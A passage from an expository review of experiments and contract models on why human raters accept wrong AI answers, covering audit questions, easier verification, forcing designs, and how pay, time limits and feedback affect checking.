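Here μ(*b*) is how much the worker values the bonus, *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear. In the worked example, a buyer who plants errors in 5% of tasks must pay a bonus of about $114 for each one caught. The average payment is $4 per task, the same as the cost of the check, and it doesn't change as the AI improves.

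In this model, the worker must supply the right answer. If the task is only to approve or reject, a rater could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the buyer would also have to include answers known to be right and penalize raters for rejecting them. The scheme has not yet been tested on people. Yin and colleagues simulated it on survey and protein data, assuming that workers respond to pay exactly as the model predicts.

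### Expert checks and self-consistency

Rating often means choosing the better of two answers, and reasonable people may disagree about which it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this kind of work as a contract between a company and one rater. The rater chooses η, the share of comparisons to treat carefully, and picks at random in the rest. The company never sees η. It sees *n* monitored comparisons, each of which the rater passes or fails, with

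> chance of passing = (1 + *c*η) ÷ 2

The number *c*, between 0 and 1, measures how informative the monitoring is. The company can monitor raters in two ways. In expert monitoring, an expert judges the same pair, and the rater passes if they agree. *c* may be small in this case, because many pairs are close calls on which even careful people disagree. In self-consistency monitoring, the company shows the rater the same pair twice, and the rater passes by choosing the same answer both times. If careful raters nearly always repeat their choice, *c* is close to 1.

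When *c* is 0.98, a rater who is always careful passes 99% of the time, and one who is careful half the time passes 74.5%. When *c* is 0.2, they pass 60% and 55% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 comparisons to assess one rater reasonably well. They point out that a company that could pay experts for that many comparisons could have them do the rating instead.

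The company then ties pay to the results. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a bonus if the rater passes enough comparisons, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the share passed. The rater maximizes the value of the pay minus the cost of effort, and the company maximizes the value of careful work minus the pay. The theorem concerns how much the company loses by not seeing η. Up to a constant factor, and for large *n*, the loss is

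> binary contract: 1 ÷ √(*I* × *n* × log *n*)
>
> linear contract: 1 ÷ (*I* × *n*)

*I* is the Fisher information, which measures how much one monitored comparison reveals about η. It equals *c*² ÷ (1 − *c*²η\*²), where η\* is the level of care the company would choose if it could observe care directly. No contract can beat the linear rate. Raising the sample from 25 to 100 comparisons would cut the loss to a quarter of its original size under a linear contract, but only to about two-fifths under a binary one.

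The binary contract does worse because a rater well above the pass mark gains almost nothing from more care, and so cuts back until they are only just safe. A larger sample makes the test more accurate, but it also lets the rater aim closer to the mark. The loss arises because raters dislike risk, so the company has to compensate careful ones for the chance of failing through bad luck. In the same model, there would be no loss if raters didn't mind risk, however small the sample.

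Liu and colleagues tested the formulas in calculations based on existing preference data, and self-consistency generally did better than expert monitoring. This result depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer or better-written answer would be perfectly consistent without checking anything. Self-consistency can therefore detect random clicking, but it would miss the kind of over-acceptance that worries buyers most.

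### Golden questions

The company can also mix in audit questions, or "golden questions", for which it already knows the correct verdict. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this method with the same two players. The rater chooses a level of care θ, and the company sees only the answers to *n* golden questions. It estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes those answers most probable. It pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

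Their theorem says that some contract of this kind leads the rater to choose exactly the level of care the company wants, with

> variance of the pass-or-fail result ≤ constant ÷ √(*n* × log *n*)

and that no contract can guarantee a faster rate. If the rater's care were fixed in advance, the variance would shrink exponentially with *n*. It shrinks much more slowly here because the rater again cuts back towards the pass mark. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions.

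They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person had to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the golden questions contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". The table shows how well people did on the remaining seven pairs.

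| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Disguised golden questions therefore seem somewhat better at separating careful raters from careless ones, although each person judged only seven other pairs. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. The task also didn't require much checking, since people could usually find the safer answer by reading the two texts.

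### Where audits break down

A rater who recognizes the audit questions can check those and approve everything else. In the planted-error example, a rater who spots half of the planted errors at a glance has much less incentive to check the remaining tasks, and the bonus would have to roughly double to restore that incentive. Raters can also work together to identify audit questions, and Liu and colleagues cite research on how groups of workers can do this. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine AI mistakes that earlier workers corrected, because a rater should be able to recognize one only by checking the answer. If the planted errors are crudely altered dates or names, raters might learn to skim for those instead.

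Agreement checks can reward raters for making a common mistake. Suppose the buyer pays a bonus when two raters give the same verdict, and 90% of raters approve a fluent but wrong answer. A rater who checks the answer and rejects it earns the bonus only 10% of the time, while one who approves it without looking earns it 90% of the time. At the 45% over-acceptance rate from the first table, rejecting the answer would still earn the bonus slightly more often, so agreement pay works only while most raters catch the error. A buyer who uses the majority verdict as the answer key creates the same incentive to match the majority.

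Golden questions need nearly certain answers, but some tasks have no known answer, and those may be where careful checking would be most useful. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to select the pairs on which it is most confident, and suggest that experts could then filter the list. But a reward model learns from raters' verdicts, so the model may well repeat an error that fools most raters. The pair would then either be left out or enter the answer key with the wrong answer marked as correct. Past mistakes are limited in a similar way, because the buyer can reuse only the ones that somebody caught.

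Raters may then learn to look for the errors that audits cover and neglect the rest, which would recreate the multitask problem within checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to another. A buyer of ratings could pay bonuses for simple factual checks, where audits are reliable, and give difficult answers to experts on a fixed wage. The experts would have no reason to rush, but the buyer would still depend on their willingness to check without a reward.

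## Experiments that make checking cheaper or dearer

A buyer who can't see whether raters check answers can still change how much work checking takes. Making it easier should reduce over-acceptance if raters weigh the effort, but should make little difference if they never consider checking.

The cost-benefit account of over-acceptance comes from five experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues designed to test this prediction. Earlier studies had found that people still accepted wrong AI answers when the answers came with explanations, and some researchers had concluded that over-acceptance was an unavoidable part of human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had taken too much effort to study. When an AI justifies its answer to a reading-comprehension question in prose, studying the justification takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

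### The maze task

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to decide which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit. The researchers had chosen its suggestions in advance and made 20% of them wrong, so its accuracy was close to the 83.5% that people achieved on their own in pilot tests. They used four exits rather than two so that someone guessing at random would agree with a quarter of the wrong suggestions instead of half.

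The mazes were easy (10 × 10 cells), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by tracing the route instead of solving the maze.

The researchers recruited people on Prolific and paid them a flat $4 for 20 minutes. Participants first solved a few mazes alone, then practised with the AI, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the main phase this feedback stopped. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was, but it had made mistakes during practice. People in the easy and medium conditions judged 30 mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions, and people in the hard condition judged 15.

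### Easier and harder explanations

Study 1 had 340 participants, half with highlights and half without. In hard mazes, a typical participant accepted about 67% of the wrong suggestions without highlights and 27% with them. These estimates are derived from model coefficients in an earlier paper on the same study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Raw averages across all participants would differ somewhat.

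The main results are differences in log-odds, not percentage points. The odds of over-acceptance are the chance of accepting a wrong suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it, so a 67% chance means odds of about 2 to 1. The table converts these differences into odds ratios. In hard mazes, for example, the odds were 5.7 times as high without highlights as with them. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

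| Study | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of over-acceptance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation against highlights, easy mazes | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| 1 | No explanation against highlights, medium mazes | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| 1 | No explanation against highlights, hard mazes | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| 2 | Written route against highlights, medium mazes | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| 2 | Written route against highlights, hard mazes | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
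| 4 | $0.01 bonus against $0.50 bonus, hard mazes | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 4 | No explanation against highlights, hard mazes | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlights would also help in medium mazes, but this prediction failed. However, the interval for medium mazes is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and none, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for hard mazes. Study 1 is therefore good evidence that highlights helped in hard mazes, but weak evidence that they helped more there than in medium ones.

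The result for easy mazes is not very informative, because there was almost no over-acceptance for highlights to reduce. The researchers had predicted no effect because highlights save little effort when a maze is easy to solve. But they had kept only the easy mazes that every pilot tester solved, and the coefficients imply that without highlights, a typical participant accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong suggestions in easy mazes, compared with about 20% in medium mazes.

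Study 2 gave the AI's route in words, such as "left, up, right", which was harder to check than highlights because people had to follow it on the maze themselves. The odds of over-acceptance were about five times as high with the written route as with highlights. In a further analysis, the written route did not reduce over-acceptance compared with no explanation, but it did not increase it either, which counts against the idea that people trust an AI more simply because it offers an explanation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, which weakens the comparison between them. They recruited 170 new people for the written route and compared them with the 170 from Study 1 who had seen highlights.

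In Study 3, the researchers made errors in hard mazes even more obvious. For 16 new participants, the line stopped when it reached a wall. For another 15, it changed from red to blue after crossing one. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion, but with only 15 people, that result is compatible with up to 18% of people sometimes accepting one. The line that stopped did better than no explanation, but not clearly better than ordinary highlights.

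The blue line doesn't help decide whether over-acceptance comes from bias or from the effort of checking, because it puts the error in plain view, where both explanations predict that people will reject the suggestion. Ordinary highlights are a better test, since finding one crossed wall along a route through a 50 × 50 maze takes some attention, but a person who never meant to check might still notice the crossing by chance. The first three studies show that people can resist a wrong suggestion when the evidence against it is easy to see.

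They also paired each wrong suggestion with an explanation that exposed the mistake. This is unusual, because a language model can justify a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model helped people judge AI answers faster, but people who saw them accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors.

Before turning to mazes, the team preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph to read in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped both early because no large effect was emerging, and did not report the results. They think five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the long version without highlights mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. That explanation may be right, but reading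 text to check an answer is much closer to rating work than solving a maze is. In pilot tests of the mazes, small interface details, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, affected the results.

### Bonuses and the price of an easier check

Study 4 offered money for accuracy, which changes the reward for checking but not how easily people can see the error. This makes it a cleaner test of whether people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. All 114 participants solved hard mazes, half of them with highlights. Each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.01 in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, with the order randomized.

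The larger bonus reduced over-acceptance. A person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at $0.01 would accept about 28% at $0.50, according to the estimated ratio. Highlights had a bigger effect, since a person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without them would accept about 8% with them. A buyer of ratings might therefore gain more from making answers easier to check than from raising the bonus fiftyfold, at least if checking can be made as easy as tracing a line.

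The study has no group without a bonus. Every participant also worked under both bonus amounts, so the contrast between them may have drawn attention to the money. The next section covers bonus experiments that vary pay in other ways.

Study 5 measured how many credits 76 new participants would give up for easier checking. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The first offer for the easier option was 50 credits. The offer rose each time a participant refused it and fell each time they accepted. After five choices, the researchers treated the final offer as the amount that made the two options equally attractive. If it was 75 credits, the explanation was worth 25 credits to that person.

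Half of the participants compared easy with medium mazes, and valued highlights about 17 credits more in the medium ones. The other half compared highlights with written routes in medium mazes, and valued highlights about 19 credits more. The 2022 paper's coefficients imply that highlights were worth 25 to 27 credits in medium mazes and about 10 in easy ones, while a written route was worth about 7.

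The sums were tiny. In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so people gave up at most about 2.7 cents for highlights, or eight seconds' pay at $12 an hour. The rule for adjusting the offers was also crude. As described in the paper, it raises the offer again when someone takes the easier option twice in a row at the start, which would understate how much the keenest participants valued the help.

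People's preference for highlights doesn't show how they used them. Study 5 used medium mazes, for which Study 1 had found no clear reduction in over-acceptance. Some people may have paid for the highlighted line because it let them catch mistakes, and others because it made accepting the suggestion feel safer. Both groups would save effort, but only the first would make fewer errors.

### Why people checked without a reward

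At $12 an hour, participants' time is worth a third of a cent per second. If 20% of suggestions are wrong and checking always leads to the right exit, a $0.50 bonus makes each check worth an average of 10 cents, which covers up to 30 seconds of their time under the break-even rule. A $0.01 bonus covers only 0.6 seconds, and a flat payment gives participants no financial reason to check.

| Pay for a correct answer | Average gain from a perfect check | Checking time it pays for |
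|---|---|---|
| None (Studies 1 to 3) | 0 cents | 0 seconds |
| $0.01 | 0.2 cents | 0.6 seconds |
| $0.50 | 10 cents | 30 seconds |

Even a $0.50 bonus pays for less checking than it seems to, because a highlighted line that crosses a wall shows that the AI's exit is wrong, but not which exit is right. Someone who spots the crossing and then guesses among the other three exits earns the bonus a third of the time, so the bonus pays for only ten seconds of work. To do better, they have to solve the maze. Participants in the hard condition had 20 minutes for about 22 mazes, including practice, so they averaged less than a minute per maze, and solving one from scratch may well have taken more than 30 seconds.

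If so, the larger bonus made it worthwhile to trace a line but not to solve a whole maze, so it should have worked better for people with highlights. The analysis estimates a single bonus effect for both groups, so it doesn't test this prediction.

People still checked for no extra pay. In Study 1's hard mazes, the typical participant rejected about a third of the wrong suggestions without highlights and almost three quarters with them. Some of these rejections may have been guesses, but highlights also made people's answers more accurate, so guessing can't explain the improvement. In purely financial terms, these participants checked too much. A person who spends 40 seconds on a check, at a cost of 13 cents, behaves as if catching an error were worth about 67 cents.

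Several motives could account for the difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that some participants found the mazes enjoyable, so they may have enjoyed checking. The feedback during practice may have made people want to be right. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95% on Prolific to take part, and may have worried that careless answers would lower it. And someone who has set aside 20 minutes for a study may not feel that each extra second costs a third of a cent.

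In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos describes bonuses as a useful stand-in for benefits such as intrinsic satisfaction. That is reasonable, but it makes the cost-benefit account harder to refute, because if satisfaction isn't measured, it can be assigned whatever value fits the amount of checking observed. The experiments support the narrower claim that people check more when checking becomes easier or more rewarding, but they don't show that people check the right amount.

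It is also unclear how far these motives carry over to paid rating. A maze can be fun for 20 minutes, but a rater who has read AI answers all week may get much less satisfaction from finding another mistake, in which case pay would matter more.

### When the answer is in doubt

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) seem to have found that explanations helped with easy decisions but not with hard ones, the opposite of Study 1. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. An AI system suggested a profession, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

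The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI suggestion. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

> difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all five. The AI was wrong about 14 of the biographies, whose scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of these, mixed with 14 others that the AI got right.

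At the easy end of the scale, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about three times as high without highlights as with them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and, by the fitted coefficients, disappeared at a score of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree on a profession. In harder cases, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong suggestions than people without, but the evidence that highlights did harm is weak. The change in the highlights' effect with difficulty was only just significant (p = 0.039), and a similar pattern in accuracy was not significant. There were only 14 biographies, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the result.

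"Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but anyone who does the work will find a definite answer. An ambiguous biography is no longer than a clear one, and extra work may not settle whether its subject is a physician or a surgeon. The explanations also differ. A line through a maze is a complete argument for the AI's answer that people can check step by step. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but not whether it was right.

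This difference fits the break-even formula. Suppose a check costs 5 cents and 20% of answers are wrong. If the check finds 90% of errors, it is worthwhile only when catching an error is worth at least 28 cents. If it finds 5%, catching an error must be worth at least $5. Highlights made checks quicker and more reliable in hard mazes, but in ambiguous biographies they could make a check quicker without making it more likely to find the error.

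The studies' findings are mostly consistent, except on easy decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that explanations add little when people can easily do the task alone. Zhang and colleagues had expected the same, and were surprised that people followed wrong suggestions even for the clearest biographies. One possible reason is that people still have to read a clear biography, while a highlight on an irrelevant word lets them see at a glance that the AI used the wrong clue. That would save effort, but nobody predicted it.

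Money can hardly have mattered in this experiment. Participants received £2.00 plus a penny for each correct answer. At their average earnings of £8.06 an hour, the bonus paid for about one second of checking per biography. In an optional survey afterwards, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI's suggestions. Their ratings hardly varied with difficulty or highlights, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI influenced people without their noticing. That would fit bias, but it would also fit a response to costs, since Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that people weigh costs subconsciously. We therefore can't use self-reports to tell the two apart.

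Rating work includes both kinds of difficulty. Checking a quotation against a long source is like solving a large maze, and a link to the right page would help a great deal. Judging advice about an unusual illness is more like judging the ambiguous biographies, because a rater who doesn't know the answer may gain nothing from seeing how the model reached its own.

### Making acceptance slower

A designer can make it harder to accept an answer immediately, instead of making checks easier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing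 a different one.

In two of the designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, participants had to do something first:

- click a button to see the suggestion
- give their own answer, which they could then revise
- wait 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

The results below are for meals where the AI was wrong.

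| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Identified the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Accepted the AI's whole answer, including the replacement | 30% | 26% | – |

The fall from 64% to 48% was statistically significant, but the fall from 30% to 26% was not. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about as well with the forcing designs as with immediate suggestions.

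People without AI found the right ingredient for about half of these meals, while people who were immediately shown a wrong suggestion did so for only 8%. Many of them must have been able to find the right ingredient but accepted a worse one. They had little financial reason to look for it. The researchers paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes and gave $3 to the best performer in each of three batches. With 260 people recruited, the prizes averaged about 3.5 cents per person for the whole study.

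Buçinca and colleagues explain the result with dual-process theory. They say the forcing designs interrupted fast thinking and made people think analytically. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that the designs made relying on the AI take more time or effort. At $10 an hour, a 30-second wait costs about 8 cents, and people can study the meal during the wait without losing more time. People who have to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion have already done most of the checking when it appears.

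The cost explanation doesn't easily account for the button's effect, because clicking it takes about a second. If the cost of accepting were what mattered, the button should have helped much less than the wait. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but each participant tried only two of nine designs, so the groups may have been too small to show any. All three designs gave people a chance to look at the meal before they saw the suggestion, which should also weaken anchoring. The experiment therefore fits a bias explanation at least as well as a cost explanation.

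*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* comes closer to separating the two. In one experiment, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with the help of AI suggestions. Some saw a full explanation, some saw a partial one that left them to work out the rest, and some saw none. A second experiment used the same three conditions with a different task. In both, the partial explanation reduced over-acceptance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. The cost account predicts this, as long as the full explanation is easy to follow, whereas the partial explanation might have worked best if people mainly need a push to think.

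Forcing designs also have drawbacks. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated them as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Under a piece rate, a compulsory 30-second wait would also cut a rater's earnings unless the buyer raised the payment to match, and the rater could spend the wait looking at something else.

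### Complicated checks in medicine

In their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) suggest that the work of checking also matters outside these online tasks. Specialists had commonly thought that automation bias arises when people do several things at once, like Skitka's students with their joysticks. Lyell and Coiera also found it among people with a single task, usually a diagnosis, when the machine's advice was complicated to verify. They link the bias to cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and memory.

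That pattern agrees with the maze experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker. The review compares separate studies, and tasks that are complicated to verify are probably harder in other ways too. Few of the studies tested whether people with automation made significantly more errors than people without it, so it is often unclear how many of the errors the automation caused.

Later experiments on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions gave mixed results. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed errors the software failed to flag and acted on false warnings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these mistakes. But a more complex task doesn't necessarily make a given warning harder to check, so this only indirectly tests how the effort of checking affects reliance on the software.

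Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking directly by recording how much of the relevant drug information people viewed. People with software support viewed less of it than people without. When the software was wrong, those who had checked less made more prescribing errors. The researchers did not assign people to check more or less, so differences in carefulness or knowledge could explain part of that link. Still, the link suggests that many of the errors happened because people never opened the relevant information, rather than because they read it and then followed the software anyway.

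*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most experiments on forcing designs have lasted a single session. Raters may work for months and learn from one another which checks they can skip. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) explores this kind of learning in a computer simulation. When the simulated users could see others relying on unverified answers, they stopped verifying too. Making verification easier did not reduce the losses from overreliance, but making it highly visible led nearly all of them to verify.

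## Experiments that change pay, stakes and time

If over-acceptance is a response to incentives, people should approve fewer wrong answers when accuracy earns them more, and should approve more of them when rejecting an answer takes extra work. The larger bonus in the maze study reduced over-acceptance, but every participant worked under both bonuses. Other researchers have given different people different pay, workloads or time limits. Their results vary widely, partly because some of the rewards were tiny and some tasks gave people no way to find the right answer.

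### Extra work for rejecting an answer

Beck and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted from it by an AI system, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of a real language model. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

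Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the correct value, and they flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a regression that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, accuracy did not differ between the groups. With four wrong figures and three right ones, a two-point gain in accuracy means the false-rejection rate must have fallen by almost five percentage points, plus enough to offset the extra wrong figures they accepted.

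The cost explanation predicts that people will reject fewer answers when rejecting takes more work. The strong version of the bias explanation does not, because both groups saw the same figures from the same supposed AI. But the drop in false rejections could also be due to people taking a second look. Someone who wrongly rejects a figure and must then find a better one has to search the table again, and may discover that the AI was right.

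Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the figures and another could correct those the first group flags. The judges would then have no reason to approve errors to avoid correcting them, though they might also go back to rejecting more figures that are right.

### A prize for the most accurate tenth

Half of the participants could also win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. This offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or over-acceptance.

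The prize was worth an average of 7.5p per participant, or 3.8% of the £1.95 each earned for the task. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table, so at the same rate of pay the prize would pay for two more seconds per table. Even someone whose extra care raised their chance of winning from 5% to 25% would have gained only 15p on average. The cost explanation predicts no change when a bonus is below the break-even value, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

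Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the prize may have been too small or too hard to win. They also suggest that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. The types of error people caught partly support this. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, which they could spot by looking at the table. They corrected only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on valid values. Those rules were at the bottom of the screen, so a larger prize might have led more people to read them, but not necessarily to understand them.

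The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no difference to how people judged the remaining seven. Somebody who weighs whether checking is worth the effort should check more after noticing three errors in a row, and somebody swayed by first impressions should trust the AI more after three correct figures. Neither happened, although people who missed the early errors could not have learned from them.

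Attitudes to AI predicted mistakes better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the right figures.

This finding fits bias better than any other in the study, because everyone judged the same ten tables and a general opinion of AI could not help anyone identify the wrong figures. Enthusiasts may also have checked less because they expected fewer errors, which is consistent with the cost explanation. If so, they were responding to costs but underestimating the error rate, which is the weaker kind of bias. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics may explain the pattern.

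### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a time limit and a larger reward. Their participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

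Participants could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. The researchers set it to give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves, so following it was not always a sign of deference.

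In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot, 74.6% followed its wrong answers without the time limit and 72.3% did with it. Both explanations predict more over-acceptance under time pressure, so the result is surprising but doesn't favour either one.

One possible reason is that consulting a chatbot takes time. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, and some people may have run out of time before entering the chatbot's answer. Consistent with this, people also followed fewer of its correct answers under the limit (67.4% instead of 80.3%). The difference between these two changes was not statistically significant.

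The follow rates alone understate the effect of time pressure, because the limit did more harm to people who resisted the chatbot. Across all three experiments, people given a wrong answer by the chatbot rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time. Under the time limit, they did so 6.2% of the time, and in another 13.8% of cases they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a wrong one of their own. In the pooled analysis, the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than correcting it, were 3.2 times as high under the limit, with a wide interval of 1.03 to 9.88.

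Raters face a different trade-off because the AI's answer is already on their screen and they can approve it in a second. A tight time limit makes checking harder without making acceptance harder, so it could increase over-acceptance more than it did in this experiment.

### A bonus, a lottery and feedback at once

For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people on Prolific. About half earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received no bonus and no feedback.

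| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus, lottery and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle without access to the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

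People with the bonus and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

The reward was also large enough to matter. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so a check that always led to the right answer was worth 10 cents on average, excluding the lottery. At $12 an hour, that pays for 30 seconds of work, the same as the larger bonus in the maze study and far more than the two seconds in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

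The study can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people received both. In the break-even formula, a bonus raises the value of catching an error, while feedback can raise a person's estimate of how often the AI errs. Someone who has just learned that three of the chatbot's answers were wrong has a reason to check the next one, even without a bonus. People may also try harder because they dislike being told they are wrong. Separating the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback would require at least two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

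A buyer of ratings can pay bonuses on a sample of audited tasks, but can give immediate feedback only on tasks with known answers, which don't need a rater. If feedback produced most of the effect in this experiment, a bonus alone may achieve much less.

People with the bonus and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Some of them could not have done better, because people without the chatbot failed to solve 35.8% of the puzzles even with these incentives. Others may have decided that 10 cents was too little for the time it would take to solve a puzzle from scratch. These incentives were therefore not enough to eliminate over-acceptance, but other incentives might be.

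A comparison with people working alone is less encouraging than the rejection rates. A wrong chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 12 percentage points without a bonus or feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%), and by about 19 points with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). Each participant attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the larger drop could be due to chance. The bonus and feedback clearly made people better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm a wrong chatbot did, compared with having no chatbot. Wharton Executive Education (2026) nonetheless describes the effect of incentives and feedback as the more optimistic finding of the research.

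### What confidence reveals

People who knowingly skip a check because it isn't worth their time should realize they might be wrong, so their confidence should roughly match the AI's accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged 77.0% confidence in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

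This suggests that many people misjudged the chatbot instead of taking a calculated risk. But they were also overconfident without it. In the third experiment, they averaged 77.5% confidence on the puzzle they attempted alone, which about 53% of them solved. On the other puzzles, where they had the chatbot, they averaged 82.2% confidence and solved about 56%. Their overall overconfidence was therefore roughly 25 points with or without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, however, they solved only 37.7% of the puzzles and were no less confident, so the gap was about 44 points.

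Someone used to chatbots that solve such puzzles correctly could reasonably have started with a high opinion of this one, but feedback should have lowered it. Yet people who received feedback along with the bonus were not significantly less confident than the others.

### Declining to answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on reliance on AI, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. They could say "I don't know" to any question, which takes almost no effort, unlike checking an answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

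In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the first two, people with access to AI advice could choose whether to request it. In the third, the advice appeared automatically.

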